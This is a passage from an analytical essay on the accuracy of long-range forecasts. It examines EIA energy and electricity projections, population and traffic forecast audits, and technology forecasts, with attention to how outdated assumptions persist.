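EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers the editions from 1994 onwards, reports an average error of 9.2% for total energy use, up from 1.7%, and 81% of the projections were too high. Part of the increase in error comes from longer horizons, since many of the later projections reach twenty years ahead.

The agency's tables allow editions to be compared at the same forecast horizon. The projection for four years ahead was too high in all fifteen editions from 1997 to 2011, by about 7% on average. These errors are far from independent, because the recession of 2008 and 2009 affected several editions at once. In the editions from 2012 to 2015, the four-year projections were within 1.5% of the actual figures.

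In the 2005 edition, EIA expected Americans to use 30% more energy in 2021 than they did. A forecast of no change from 2004 would have been 3% too high, but nobody had a good reason to make one in 2005. Energy use had grown by about 1.2% a year since 1993, and the agency projected 1.4%. Once growth stopped, EIA revised its projections quickly, and its error for 2021 fell from 22% in the 2007 edition to 8% in the 2009 edition. The forecasts of total energy use therefore show a large error from a wrong assumption but little sign of assumption drag.

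The record for particular fuels is different. The table gives the error in EIA's main projection for 2021, by edition.

| Edition | Total energy | Electricity sales | Coal use | Solar generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | +22% | +21% | +158% | −98% |
| 2009 | +8% | +10% | +128% | −89% |
| 2011 | +8% | +6% | +102% | −89% |
| 2013 | +4% | +6% | +78% | −77% |
| 2015 | +4% | +4% | +82% | −68% |
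| 2017 | +3% | +1% | +43% | −38% |
| 2019 | +3% | +2% | +9% | −4% |
| 2021 | −2% | −3% | +1% | +2% |

Some of the improvement down each column comes from the shorter horizon. In the 2015 edition, the total was only 4% too high, but coal was 82% too high and solar was 68% too low. Generation from all sources has to add up to demand, so an overestimate of coal power has to be offset by an underestimate of another source. The agency overestimated coal in 98% of its projections of power generation since 2007, and usually underestimated gas, wind and solar.

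### Solar power

The best-known example of solar projections being repeatedly revised upwards comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy. For years, its annual world outlooks showed new solar installations levelling off near their current rate, but installations kept climbing. After several successive editions, the results had contradicted the assumption of levelling off, at least for anyone who read the outlooks as forecasts.

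The American projections show more clearly where such an assumption can come from. In every EIA edition from 2009 to 2014, projected solar output grew quickly until 2016, then rose by less than 8% in total over the next five years. Actual output tripled over those five years. The main federal tax credit for solar power was due to shrink at the end of 2016, and EIA assumes as a matter of policy that tax credits end on the dates set in law. Congress extended the credit in December 2015, and in the next edition the agency raised its projection for 2021 from 52 to 115 billion kilowatt-hours.

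The actual figure was 164 billion, so the new projection was still 30% too low. The same revision moved the 2021 projection for wind, which had a similar credit, from 39% too low to 14% too high. The legal assumption seems to explain much of the error, but EIA was also revising other inputs for renewable energy at the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also cites rapidly falling costs, higher output per unit of capacity and state requirements as causes.

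The assumption that the tax credit would end on schedule matched the law at the time, but it was doubtful as a prediction, because Congress had often extended such credits before. The rapid growth of solar power was already clear by 2015. Output had risen fivefold in three years, from 5.6 to 28.9 billion kilowatt-hours, though better data on small installations may account for some of that. The agency then projected that output would less than double in the next seven years. If the projection is taken as a forecast, it is one of the clearest examples of assumption drag in the American record.

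EIA has a fair point that its solar errors were small in absolute terms. From 2006 to 2021, its solar projections were too low by an average of 38 billion kilowatt-hours, while natural gas generated 1,474 billion in 2021 alone. The large percentage error in solar did little to distort the total, but it mattered a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build a solar factory or a coal plant. By 2025, solar supplied 7% of American electricity, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

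### The defence that these are projections

EIA regards its outlooks as conditional projections, not forecasts. The main condition is that current laws stay as they are. Holte and Reiser explained in their review that Congress and government departments use the model to find out what a proposed law would do, which requires a baseline without it. They conceded that assuming unchanged laws "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error", and that many users treat the results as forecasts anyway.

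For decades, EIA called its main projection the Reference case. *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) renames it the Counterfactual Baseline because readers kept mistaking it for the agency's preferred or most likely case. EIA built the projection the same way as before.

This is a good defence of the tax-credit assumption, because a baseline that guessed at future laws would be useless for measuring the effect of a new one. It is a much weaker defence of the other assumptions. EIA also assumes that other trends will be consistent with past and present market behaviour, and it takes economic growth and oil prices from outside the model. These are beliefs about the world, and the need to analyse proposed laws does not excuse errors in them. EIA attributes its overestimates of energy use partly to slow growth after 2008, the pandemic and a shift towards less energy-intensive business, as well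 as to new efficiency rules.

EIA's alternative cases do not fully answer the criticism either. Most assume the same laws as the main case, and in some years gas production exceeded even the projection based on unusually plentiful supply and fast technical progress.

The defence does shift some of the responsibility to users of the projections. EIA acknowledges that new laws tend to reduce energy use per dollar of output, and its projections of that ratio were too high 96% of the time. The projections are legitimate as a baseline, but a utility that copies them into its own plans without correcting for this bias is relying on an outdated assumption.

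### Electricity demand before and after the data centres

Growth in American electricity demand has changed direction twice since the 1990s, and EIA's projections lagged or overshot each time. In the 1994 edition, the agency expected sales to grow by 1.2% a year, but they grew by about 2.5% a year until 2000. By the 2002 edition, it had raised its projection to 1.9% a year to 2020, close to the growth of the previous decade. Growth soon slowed, and the 2002 projection for 2020 was 32% higher than actual sales of 3,718 billion kilowatt-hours.

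In 2002 the higher rate was a reasonable reading of the data. The forecasts in the 2013 to 2015 editions are harder to justify. EIA still expected growth of about 0.8% to 1.1% a year up to 2021, but sales in 2014 were slightly lower than in 2007. The agency may have been waiting for a recovery from the recession, as planners had in the late 1970s, but after seven flat years this was at least mild assumption drag. The resulting errors were small because the growth rates were low and the horizons short.

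By the 2017 edition, the projected growth rate to 2021 had fallen to 0.5%. Growth then picked up again. EIA (2026) reports that demand grew about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 0.1% from 2005 to 2019, and attributes the increase to data centres. The agency's 2026 outlook uses a slightly different measure and puts recent growth at 2.1%. Only a small part of the growth since 2020 is recovery from the pandemic, since sales fell by less than 1% that year.

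A planner who assumed in 2020 that demand would stay nearly flat was not showing assumption drag, because fifteen years of data supported the assumption and the trend changed only afterwards. By 2025, when consumption reached its second record in a row, the same assumption would have been hard to defend.

Forecasters have noticed the change, but EIA's long-range forecasts don't appear to repeat the mistake of 2002, which was to treat a few years of fast growth as permanent. Across its 2026 cases, electricity use grows by 0.9% to 1.6% a year up to 2050, compared with 2.1% over the last five years. If growth continued at 2.1%, even the highest case would be too low.

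The data centre projections deserve more suspicion. In all its cases EIA assumes that the number of installed AI servers will grow exponentially until at least 2040. In its High Electricity Demand case this growth lasts until 2050, when the servers use 818 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than sixteen times as much as in 2020, compared with about 445 billion in the main case. The difference comes from assumptions about how long the growth lasts, how much power the servers draw and how fast they become more efficient. There is no long record against which to check these assumptions, and forecasters who extended exponential trends in energy use have often been wrong.

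At 1.6% a year, national consumption would rise from about 4,200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to about 6,200 billion in 2050. If servers used only half of the 818 billion, the 2050 total would be about 7% lower, which is a respectable error by the standards of this field. But growth since 2025 would be 20% lower, and the shortfall would be concentrated in a few places. EIA expects server demand to grow fastest in the regions that include Virginia and Texas, where utilities could be left with power stations they do not need.

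Some private forecasts show steeper growth in the near term. *Watch Those Assumptions!* (Pielke, 2026) cites the consultancy ICF, which expects peak electricity demand in the United States to rise by 14% by 2030 and 54% by 2050, and Deloitte, which expects a rise of 26% by 2035. These forecasts can be correct even if energy demand in North America does not grow, as the IEA's latest world outlook projects, because they cover peak electricity demand rather than total energy. Pielke argues that the forecasts and the outlook cannot both be correct, but in most of EIA's 2026 cases, total energy use is flat or falls slightly while electricity use rises by a quarter or more, partly because electric cars replace petrol ones.

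EIA revised its short-term forecasts of US electricity demand during 2026. In January it expected demand to grow by 1% that year and 3% in 2027 (Colman, *EIA projects US electricity demand growth through 2027*, 2026). In June it forecast growth of 1.8% in 2026, from 4,195 billion to 4,271 billion kilowatt-hours, and 3.0% in 2027, to 4,397 billion (Reuters, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026). By October it had raised its growth forecast for 2026 to 2.2% and cut its forecast for 2027 to 1.6% (Enerdata, *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year*, 2026).

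From the same starting point, the October growth rates imply about 1% less consumption in 2027 than the June forecast did. This small cut doesn't prove that the data-centre forecasts are too high, and the agency still expects commercial users, including data centres, to increase their consumption by 2.8% in 2027. If demand does fall short, the 2026 forecasts, like the 2002 projection, will have been wrong even though recent data supported them.

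## Later audits of population and traffic forecasts

Demographers use the same method for nearly all national population forecasts. When two of these forecasts disagree, the cause is usually their assumptions or starting data. The effect of a wrong assumption is therefore easier to see in population forecasts than in the other four fields Ascher studied.

### The cohort-component method

In the cohort-component method, a demographer divides the population into groups by age and sex and moves each group forward in time, subtracting expected deaths and adjusting for expected migration. Expected births form a new youngest group. The table shows one twenty-year step for an imaginary country and leaves out anyone over 80.

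| Age group | Now | In 20 years | Where the new figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 100,000 | 100,000 | The 50,000 women now aged 20–39 have 2 children each |
| 20–39 | 100,000 | 104,000 | 99% of those now aged 0–19 survive, and 5,000 migrants arrive |
| 40–59 | 100,000 | 97,000 | 97% of those now aged 20–39 survive |
| 60–79 | 80,000 | 85,000 | 85% of those now aged 40–59 survive |
| Total | 380,000 | 386,000 | |

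Real forecasts use narrower age groups and shorter steps, but the arithmetic is the same. If women have 1.5 children each instead of 2, there will be 75,000 children, and the forecast will be 33% too high for children, exactly right for everyone older and 7% too high for the total. Over the next twenty years the error for children stays at 33%, because their mothers were already alive when the demographer made the forecast. In the twenty years after that, there are also fewer parents than forecast, so the error for children rises to 75%.

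A population changes only through births, deaths and migration. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models*, a review of official American projections, points out that a demographer who predicts all three correctly will make no error. The starting population must also be right. The method has no equivalent of Forecaster B's elasticity, which could change even when the inputs were correct. In this field, Ascher's claim that assumptions cause most of the error is therefore almost true by arithmetic. It is still unclear whether forecasters could have known better at the time, and whether another method would have led them to a better answer.

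Which assumption matters most depends on the figure being forecast. In 1989 the US Census Bureau published projections for every combination of high, middle and low fertility, mortality and immigration. Switching from middle to high fertility raised the projected number of children under 5 in 2010 by 20%, while switching the mortality assumption changed it by only 0.3%. For people aged 75 and over, fertility made no difference because they had all been born already, and mortality changed the figure by 8% to 11%. For the total population, fertility mattered slightly more than immigration. The bureau may have set its fertility range too narrow, in which case these figures understate how much fertility matters.

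### How large the errors are

In *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, a National Research Council panel compared old United Nations and World Bank population projections with later estimates. For individual countries, the absolute error averaged about 5% after five years, 9% after fifteen, 14% after twenty-five and 17% after thirty. Projections of the world total were much more accurate, because errors for different countries partly cancel and migration between countries doesn't change the total. The UN's 1958 projection for 2000, for example, was only 3.6% too high.

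The panel also looked at whether demographers had improved. The average error for a country's population in 2000 fell from 18% in a 1972 forecast to 4% in a 1994 forecast, mostly because the target year was closer. The decline resembles the advantage of newer forecasts that Ascher found, but among forecasts with the same horizon, those from the 1990s were only slightly better than those from the 1970s. Demographers had improved more before then. Keyfitz found that UN forecasts made in the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those made a decade earlier.

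Part of the error came from bad data about the present rather than beliefs about the future. On average, forecasters started with a population that was wrong by about 3%. This accounted for at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections, but only about 10% in thirty-year ones. Nigeria's 1991 census led demographers to cut their estimates of its population by almost 30%. Mistaken estimates of current fertility also accounted for half of the error in projected fertility that the panel could explain. A demographer who believes that women have six children each when they have five will overestimate future fertility even after predicting the decline correctly. Such an error is assumption drag only if the demographer ignores better data that are available.

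Migration errors accounted for at least as much of the error in country totals as fertility errors did. Forecasters predicted the direction of net migration correctly in only 60% of cases. Many of the largest errors involved refugees or sudden flows of workers to oil-rich countries. These were not cases of assumption drag, because the old assumption had fitted the data until the flow began.

Soviet life expectancy is a much better example of drag in the panel's mortality record. It stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years from 1970 onwards, yet every projection assumed that it would rise. By the 1990s that assumption had been wrong for more than twenty years. The forecasters had some excuse, because Soviet mortality data were poor. Elsewhere they mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too little improvement. Fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America were on average 12% too low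 for the number of people aged 80 and over, and 12% too high for the number of children under 5.

### The baby boom and the fall in births

Averaging fertility forecast errors with their plus and minus signs makes the forecasts look very good, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. By this measure, the panel found that projections for industrial countries were only 1.5% too high at five years and 4.5% too high at twenty. With the signs ignored, forecasts made since the 1960s in fourteen European countries missed fertility by an average of 0.3 children per woman at fifteen years and 0.4 at twenty-five. An error of 0.3 equals a fifth of all births where women have about 1.5 children each.

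American forecasters did not foresee the baby boom or its end. Smith and Tayman (2003), in *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age*, compared Census Bureau projections with later censuses. The projections published in 1953 were 14% too low for children under 5 in 1960. Those published in 1962 were too high for the same age group by 36% in 1970 and 84% in 1980, although their totals for the whole population were only 3% and 11% too high.

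Errors in the growth rate show drag more clearly than errors in the total. The next table, which uses figures from *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models*, shows projected minus actual annual US population growth, in percentage points, by each projection's starting year.

| Starting year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | −0.86 | −0.96 | −1.05 |
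| 1950 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| 1955 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| 1960 | +0.11 | +0.31 | +0.44 |
| 1965 | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| 1970 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| 1974 | −0.21 | −0.13 | |
| 1982 | −0.03 | | |

The projections were all too low until 1955 and all too high from 1960 to 1970. The 1945 projection was badly wrong, but it came before the boom. The 1965 and 1970 projections are harder to excuse, since the boom had peaked in the late 1950s. The five-year error was also about the same in 1960, 1965 and 1970, which suggests that the bureau kept lowering its projections as births fell, but not by enough to catch up. The review similarly concludes that expert judgement lagged several years behind changes in fertility. By 1974 the bureau had accepted the new trend, and its projection was slightly too low.

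### Simple and complex methods

If the cohort-component method only calculates what its assumptions imply, a much cruder method might be just as accurate. Demographers have tested this by comparing official projections with extrapolations of past growth. Smith (1997), in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models*, found seven studies that compared simpler and more complex methods for total population, and in six of them the complex methods were no more accurate.

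The most thorough of the six, by Smith and Sincich, covered projections for American states starting between the mid-1950s and the early 1980s, with horizons of five to twenty years. They compared simple extrapolations with the bureau's cohort-component projections, a statistical time-series model and two economic models, and found that nearly all the differences were small and statistically insignificant. Long (1995) found that simple extrapolation of national growth usually produced smaller errors than the bureau's projections.

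Keyfitz reached the opposite conclusion in 1981. He compared UN country projections from the late 1950s with an extrapolation of each country's growth from 1950 to 1955, and found the UN's clearly more accurate. But when he instead extrapolated the growth *projected* for 1955 to 1960, much of the UN's advantage disappeared. If those projected rates came from the UN, as seems likely, its demographers had mainly been better at judging how fast populations were growing at the time, and a simple extrapolation using their estimates gave much of the same benefit. This result therefore fits Ascher's argument better than it first appears to.

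The results also depend on the period, which an overall count of wins hides. In an earlier study, Long found that extrapolation beat the Census Bureau in 31 of 51 comparisons. It did better before 1955 and from 1966 to 1970, but worse between 1955 and 1966 and after 1970. A forecaster who always extrapolates the latest growth rate adopts a new trend automatically, which helps when the experts are slow to accept it. The same rule does badly when a boom is about to end.

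Smith's conclusion applied only to total population over horizons of five to twenty years. He also warned that extrapolating from a very short base period gives larger errors over long horizons, and that assuming constant percentage growth overstates the future population of places that have grown quickly. An analyst who picks a poor simple method can therefore do much worse than the official projection. Some demographers thought even the limited conclusion went too far. Beaumont and Isserman argued in 1987 that nobody had yet made a rigorous enough comparison.

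Long did find that the cohort-component method forecast age groups more accurately than a simple alternative, which continued each group's growth from the latest year. This was a weak comparison, because a large generation soon grows out of any age group. Smith proposed the Hamilton–Perry method as a fairer one. It needs data from only two censuses. If a county had 1,000 people aged 10–14 in 1980 and 1,100 aged 20–24 in 1990, the analyst multiplies the number aged 10–14 in 1990 by 1.1 to project the number aged 20–24 in 2000. The ratio includes the effects of both deaths and migration.

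Smith and Tayman later tested this method on American states and Florida counties and found that the full method was not consistently more accurate. Method still matters here, because an analyst forecasting the number of teenagers in ten years should start from today's children. Beyond that, separate data on deaths and migration added little accuracy.

Models that derive fertility and migration from economic conditions have a similar record. None of the three studies in Smith's review found them more accurate. In one comparison outside his review, an economic model forecast American births better than the Census Bureau did, but its forecast was made in 1979 and the bureau's in 1977. The two extra years of birth data could explain the difference in accuracy.

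### South Korea's predicted recovery

South Korean forecasters expected for years that births would recover. According to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*, Statistics Korea's projections for 2010 to 2060 put fertility in 2022 at 1.37 children per woman, or 1.00 in the low variant. The actual rate was 0.78, so even the low variant was 28% too high.

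The agency repeatedly postponed the year in which it expected fertility to reach its lowest point. This is a fairly clear case of assumption drag, because the agency kept the assumption in each new projection even after the previous date had proved wrong. Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"* reports that, because of these delays, the National Assembly Budget Office assumed no recovery at all in its own projections.

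In 2021 Statistics Korea expected South Korea's fertility rate to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024. In December 2023, after further falls, the agency changed its forecast to a low of 0.65 in 2025, according to The Japan Times (2023). The rate instead bottomed out at 0.72 in 2023, and The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 0.80 for 2025.

| Projection | Year projected | Projected fertility | Actual fertility |
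|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2060 series, middle variant | 2022 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Made in 2021 | 2024 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Made in 2023 | 2024 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Made in 2023 | 2025 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The agency's 2021 projection was nearly right, but the revision two years later was less accurate because it postponed the recovery again. Postponing it was a sensible response to the data, since earlier forecasts of a recovery had failed many times, although those failures did not rule out a recovery soon afterward.

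The rise has continued. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981, and that fertility in the third quarter was 0.9 births per woman. The government attributes the increase partly to a larger population in their thirties, which raises the number of births but does not by itself raise the number per woman. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) gives a fertility rate of 0.95 for September, up from 0.85. Fertility and births both rose by about 12% that month, so almost all of the growth in births came from higher fertility.

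It is too early to treat this as a lasting trend. Marriages, which usually lead births in South Korea, fell by 11.7% in September, though the Chuseok holiday may have delayed some registrations. The UN also assumes that fertility will rebound from its low of about 0.7, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink*, but still projects that the population will fall from around 52 million to 22 million by 2100. A few years ago, expecting a rebound looked like assumption drag. Now that fertility is rising, the disagreement is about how far it will rise.

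### Danish roads after the oil shocks

Traffic forecasters have a wider choice of methods than demographers, and they often work for agencies that want to build the project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected forecasts for 183 road and 27 rail projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998, and compared them with traffic in the first year of operation. They express the error as a percentage of the forecast, so a positive figure means traffic was higher than forecast.

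Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast, but half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20% and a quarter by more than 40%. Forecasts for roads and railways did not become more accurate over thirty years. They conclude that planners would probably gain more from realistic assumptions than from better models, and they recommend reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects.

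The average error of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% in the second half of the 1970s to 55% in the second half of the 1980s. On this measure, an error of 55% means that the forecast was about 35% below actual traffic. The forecasters had fitted their models to the years after the oil shocks, when high petrol prices and falling real wages held traffic down.

Whether a Danish forecast counts as drag depends on when planners made it. The audit uses the forecast behind the decision to build, and a road opens years after that decision. Suppose a road opened in 1987. If planners approved it in 1980, traffic had not yet started to recover. If they approved it in 1985 with the same model, they were ignoring several years of growing traffic. Both roads would add to the 55% average, which doesn't show how many there were of each kind.

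The explanation also rests on timing. Nobody reran the Danish models with different assumptions to see how much of the error would disappear. Other countries went through the same oil shocks, but the audit shows no similar decline in the accuracy of their road forecasts. This is consistent with an error in how Danish forecasters responded to the shocks, but something else specific to Denmark could also have caused it.

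### Why rail forecasts were different

Rail forecasts were far too high throughout the period. Excluding two unusual German projects, passenger numbers were on average 51% below forecast. More than nine in ten forecasts were too high. Uncertainty about incomes or fuel prices alone should produce errors in both directions, as it did for roads.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame incentives. Rail projects often compete harder for public money than road projects do, and a high passenger forecast helps a project win approval. The team gathered explanations for the errors in 234 projects, and "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for rail. For roads, the leading explanations were technical. This evidence is limited because the explanations came from both project managers and researchers, and people may misdescribe their own reasons.

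Choosing projects by their forecasts could add to the bias even when the forecasters are honest. Suppose a government has ten proposed railways that would each attract 100,000 passengers, and honest forecasts for them range from 60,000 to 140,000. If it builds the three with the highest forecasts, all three will carry fewer passengers than forecast. An audit of completed projects would find only overestimates, although the ten forecasts as a group were unbiased.

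In either case, the rail record is not evidence of assumption drag. A promoter who inflates a forecast to win funding will not correct it when new data or a better model becomes available.

### American driving

The US Department of Transportation's regular reports to Congress on the state of the country's roads include a twenty-year forecast of the total distance Americans will drive. Sundquist (2013), in *New travel demand projections are due from U.S. DOT*, checked the six reports since 1999 against actual driving. All 61 yearly figures he could test were too high. The 1999 report's forecast for 2012 was 22% too high, and the forecast for that year in the report released in 2012 was almost 11% too high.

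The 61 failures are far from independent, because the reports overlap and forecast the same years. But the forecasts rose at nearly the same rate in every report while actual growth slowed and then stopped. Sundquist notes that continuing the recent trend would have come much closer.

The department's forecasts are a clear example of assumption drag, because it kept its assumed growth rate despite contrary evidence in its own 2010 report. That report, quoted in Hulac's *Americans who drive less force a U-turn* (2015), acknowledged that driving had grown by 1.23% a year from 1998 to 2008, 0.62 percentage points less than forecast. The next report repeated the forecast of 1.85% a year and added an alternative of 1.36%, based on growth from 1995 to 2010. According to SSTI's *U.S. DOT highway travel demand estimates continue to overshoot reality* (2014), driving changed by −0.7%, 0.3% and 0.6%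 in the three years after 2010, so both forecasts of driving in 2013 were already 5% to 6% too high.

State transport departments supplied the figures, and the federal government added them up. Beth Osborne, a former senior official at the department, told Hulac that the states' estimates did not respond to the economy or petrol prices and that the states did not seem deterred by being wrong. She added that high forecasts suited the construction industry. Incentives may therefore explain these errors too.

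The department's explanation suggests that delay mattered more than incentives. McCahill (2017), in *U.S. DOT*, quotes the department as saying that many states were slow to adjust while they waited to see whether new data were a one-off or the start of a trend. The department also found that states had forecast too little driving when traffic was growing rapidly and too much when growth slowed. A state that always wanted more money for roads would have forecast too much in both periods. Incentives may still have made states slower to accept the decline than they had been to accept the growth.

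In 2014 the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) used a national model with economic and demographic inputs to cut its own twenty-year forecast of traffic growth to 1.04% a year. The department then scaled down the states' combined forecast of 1.41% to match. FHWA (2025) now expects growth of 0.7% a year over twenty years and 0.6% over thirty.

FHWA's new forecasts take their economic outlook from the forecasting firm S&P Global, which bases its population forecast on the Census Bureau's. S&P Global expects the US population to grow by only 0.2% a year until 2053, down from 1.0% over the previous three decades. If the population grew by 0.5% a year and driving per person matched the forecast, total driving would grow by about 0.9% a year, as fast as in FHWA's optimistic case. An error in the Census Bureau's assumptions about births or immigration could therefore reach road planners through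 S&P Global and FHWA, much as Ascher described.

### Travel models and traffic trends

American researchers later assembled a much larger sample than Flyvbjerg's: 1,291 road projects from six American states and four European countries. About 90% of the roads opened in 2003 or later. Traffic averaged about 6% below forecast, and the typical error, regardless of direction, was 17% of the forecast.

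The recession that began in 2008 explains most of the average shortfall. The researchers estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment when a road opened reduced its traffic by about 3%. After they adjusted for unemployment between 2008 and 2014, average traffic was 1% above forecast. The forecasters had in effect assumed that the economy would stay as it was when they made their forecasts. For a forecast made in 2006, that assumption was wrong but not outdated. The adjustment did not reduce the spread of errors, so the recession can't explain why forecasts were too high for some roads and too low for others.

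Even after the adjustment, the direction of the errors changed over time. Traffic tended to exceed the forecast on roads that opened before 2003, while Americans were driving more each year, and to fall short on roads that opened later, after driving per person had levelled off. The Department of Transportation found the same pattern in the states' national forecasts. This suggests that forecasters were slow to accept changes in the trend in either direction.

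Unlike Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the researchers found that forecasts had become more accurate. Better data and models may have helped. But the recent projects included many routine resurfacings, while the older records mostly covered major construction, so part of the improvement may have come from projects that were easier to forecast. For about 95% of the road segments, the errors were also too small to change the number of lanes.

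In the same sample, regional travel models, which simulate where people live, work and drive, had an average error of 16.9%. This was about a quarter lower than the 22.2% average error of forecasts that continued the trend in past traffic counts. Forecasters who used their judgement to combine a model with the trend did almost as well as those who used a model alone.

This counts against the view that method makes little difference, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not know the method for about half of the projects, and most of those came from a single agency. Forecasts are also more accurate for busy roads, where agencies may be more likely to use a model. The models' errors still varied less after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences, including road type.

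Travel models can be expected to forecast traffic on individual roads better than a trend does, because they require the forecaster to enter new roads and the expected homes and jobs. Past counts on nearby roads don't reflect how a new bridge or housing estate will change where people drive. National driving totals don't depend much on any one road, so the models' success on individual projects is weak evidence that they would forecast those totals better than a trend.

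## Audits of technology forecasts and the case for method

Like the travel models' advantage on individual roads, an audit of technology forecasts suggests that method matters. A consultancy now called Bryce Space and Technology scored about 300 old technology forecasts for the US defence department. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of these forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter horizons.

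Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later asked the same firm whether this held for long-range forecasts on other subjects. It chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, among them *The Limits to Growth*, *The Year 2000* and several United Nations reports. One contained no forecasts of its own. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from the other 16. The team established what had happened for 435 and analysed 423, after removing 12 with extreme errors.

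### Trends, models and experts

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and its last column covers only events that happened.

| Method | Verified forecasts | Successful | Average error in the date |
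|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion. If the forecasts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 tries. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that method makes little difference. But trends did not do significantly better than models, and the models were slightly closer on dates. The audit is therefore consistent with Ascher's view that elaborate methods are little better than simple ones.

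The two audits seem to disagree about whether accuracy falls with horizon. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond that. One reason for the disagreement is that Fye and colleagues also had short-range forecasts to compare with the long ones. Another is the 30% rule, which allows an error of three years either way at ten years but nine at thirty. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those for more than twenty years did about the same as guessing. The scoring rule probably hid a real decline in accuracy with horizon.

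### What selection and scoring do to the results

Of the 61 expert forecasts in Mullins's sample, 60 come from one panel, in a 1964 report by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. These 60 forecasts are closer to one trial of expert opinion than to the 60 separate trials that the statistical test assumes. They can show that this panel did badly, but they provide little evidence about experts in general.

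The quantitative trend forecasts come from three documents. Forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time, those in a UN study of urban and rural population 43%, and those in a UN study of agriculture 20%. Without the NASA document, the success rate for quantitative trends is 19 out of 50, or 38%, the same as for models. Mullins's analysts rated 79% of the NASA forecasts as needing moderate interpretation, the highest share for any document, so the NASA success rate depends more than usual on how generously the analysts read the forecasts.

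Accuracy also depends on the subject. Only 18% of the economic forecasts succeeded, against 41% of the demographic ones. Over half of the economic forecasts used games and scenarios, and only a tenth used quantitative methods, so scenarios look worse partly because forecasters used them on a harder subject. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists judged fewer than half of the hundred forecasts of innovations in the book *The Year 2000* good and timely, with wide variation between fields.

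The scoring could also penalize experts for events that arrived early, because Mullins treated "by 1984" as a forecast for 1984. If a panel said in 1964 that something would exist by 1984 and it arrived in 1975, the statement was true, but the audit counted it as a failure because 1975 fell outside the window of 1978 to 1990. At least some of the RAND forecasts took this form, and the events the experts foresaw came on average six years early. One forecast was that by 1984 the military would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon. The bazooka had existed since 1942, and the analysts suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

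This panel would probably still do poorly under better scoring, because only 19 of its 58 analysed forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. Fye and colleagues found instead that experts produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The first half of that conclusion did not hold in a different set of documents.

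The team left more than 40% of the usable forecasts out of the comparison because it lacked the time or evidence to check them. The easiest forecasts to check are those of quantities that agencies publish every year, and these are often well suited to trend methods. Mullins also looked for a combination of attributes that would predict accuracy and found none, but required a model to explain at least 80% of the variation. Method could have a useful effect on accuracy and still explain much less than that.

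### A random walk for technology costs

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by hindcasting, which means applying fixed rules to old data while ignoring everything that came later. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

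Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also estimates its own error. Let y(t) be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + e(t)

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and e(t) is a random shock with an average of zero. Because y is a logarithm, a constant negative μ means that the cost falls by a constant percentage. Each shock permanently changes the level from which the next year starts, which makes the series a random walk with drift.

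To forecast h years ahead, an analyst takes the average yearly change over the last m years as an estimate of μ, written μ̂, and extends it from the latest cost. The error is

h(μ − μ̂) + e(t + 1) + … + e(t + h)

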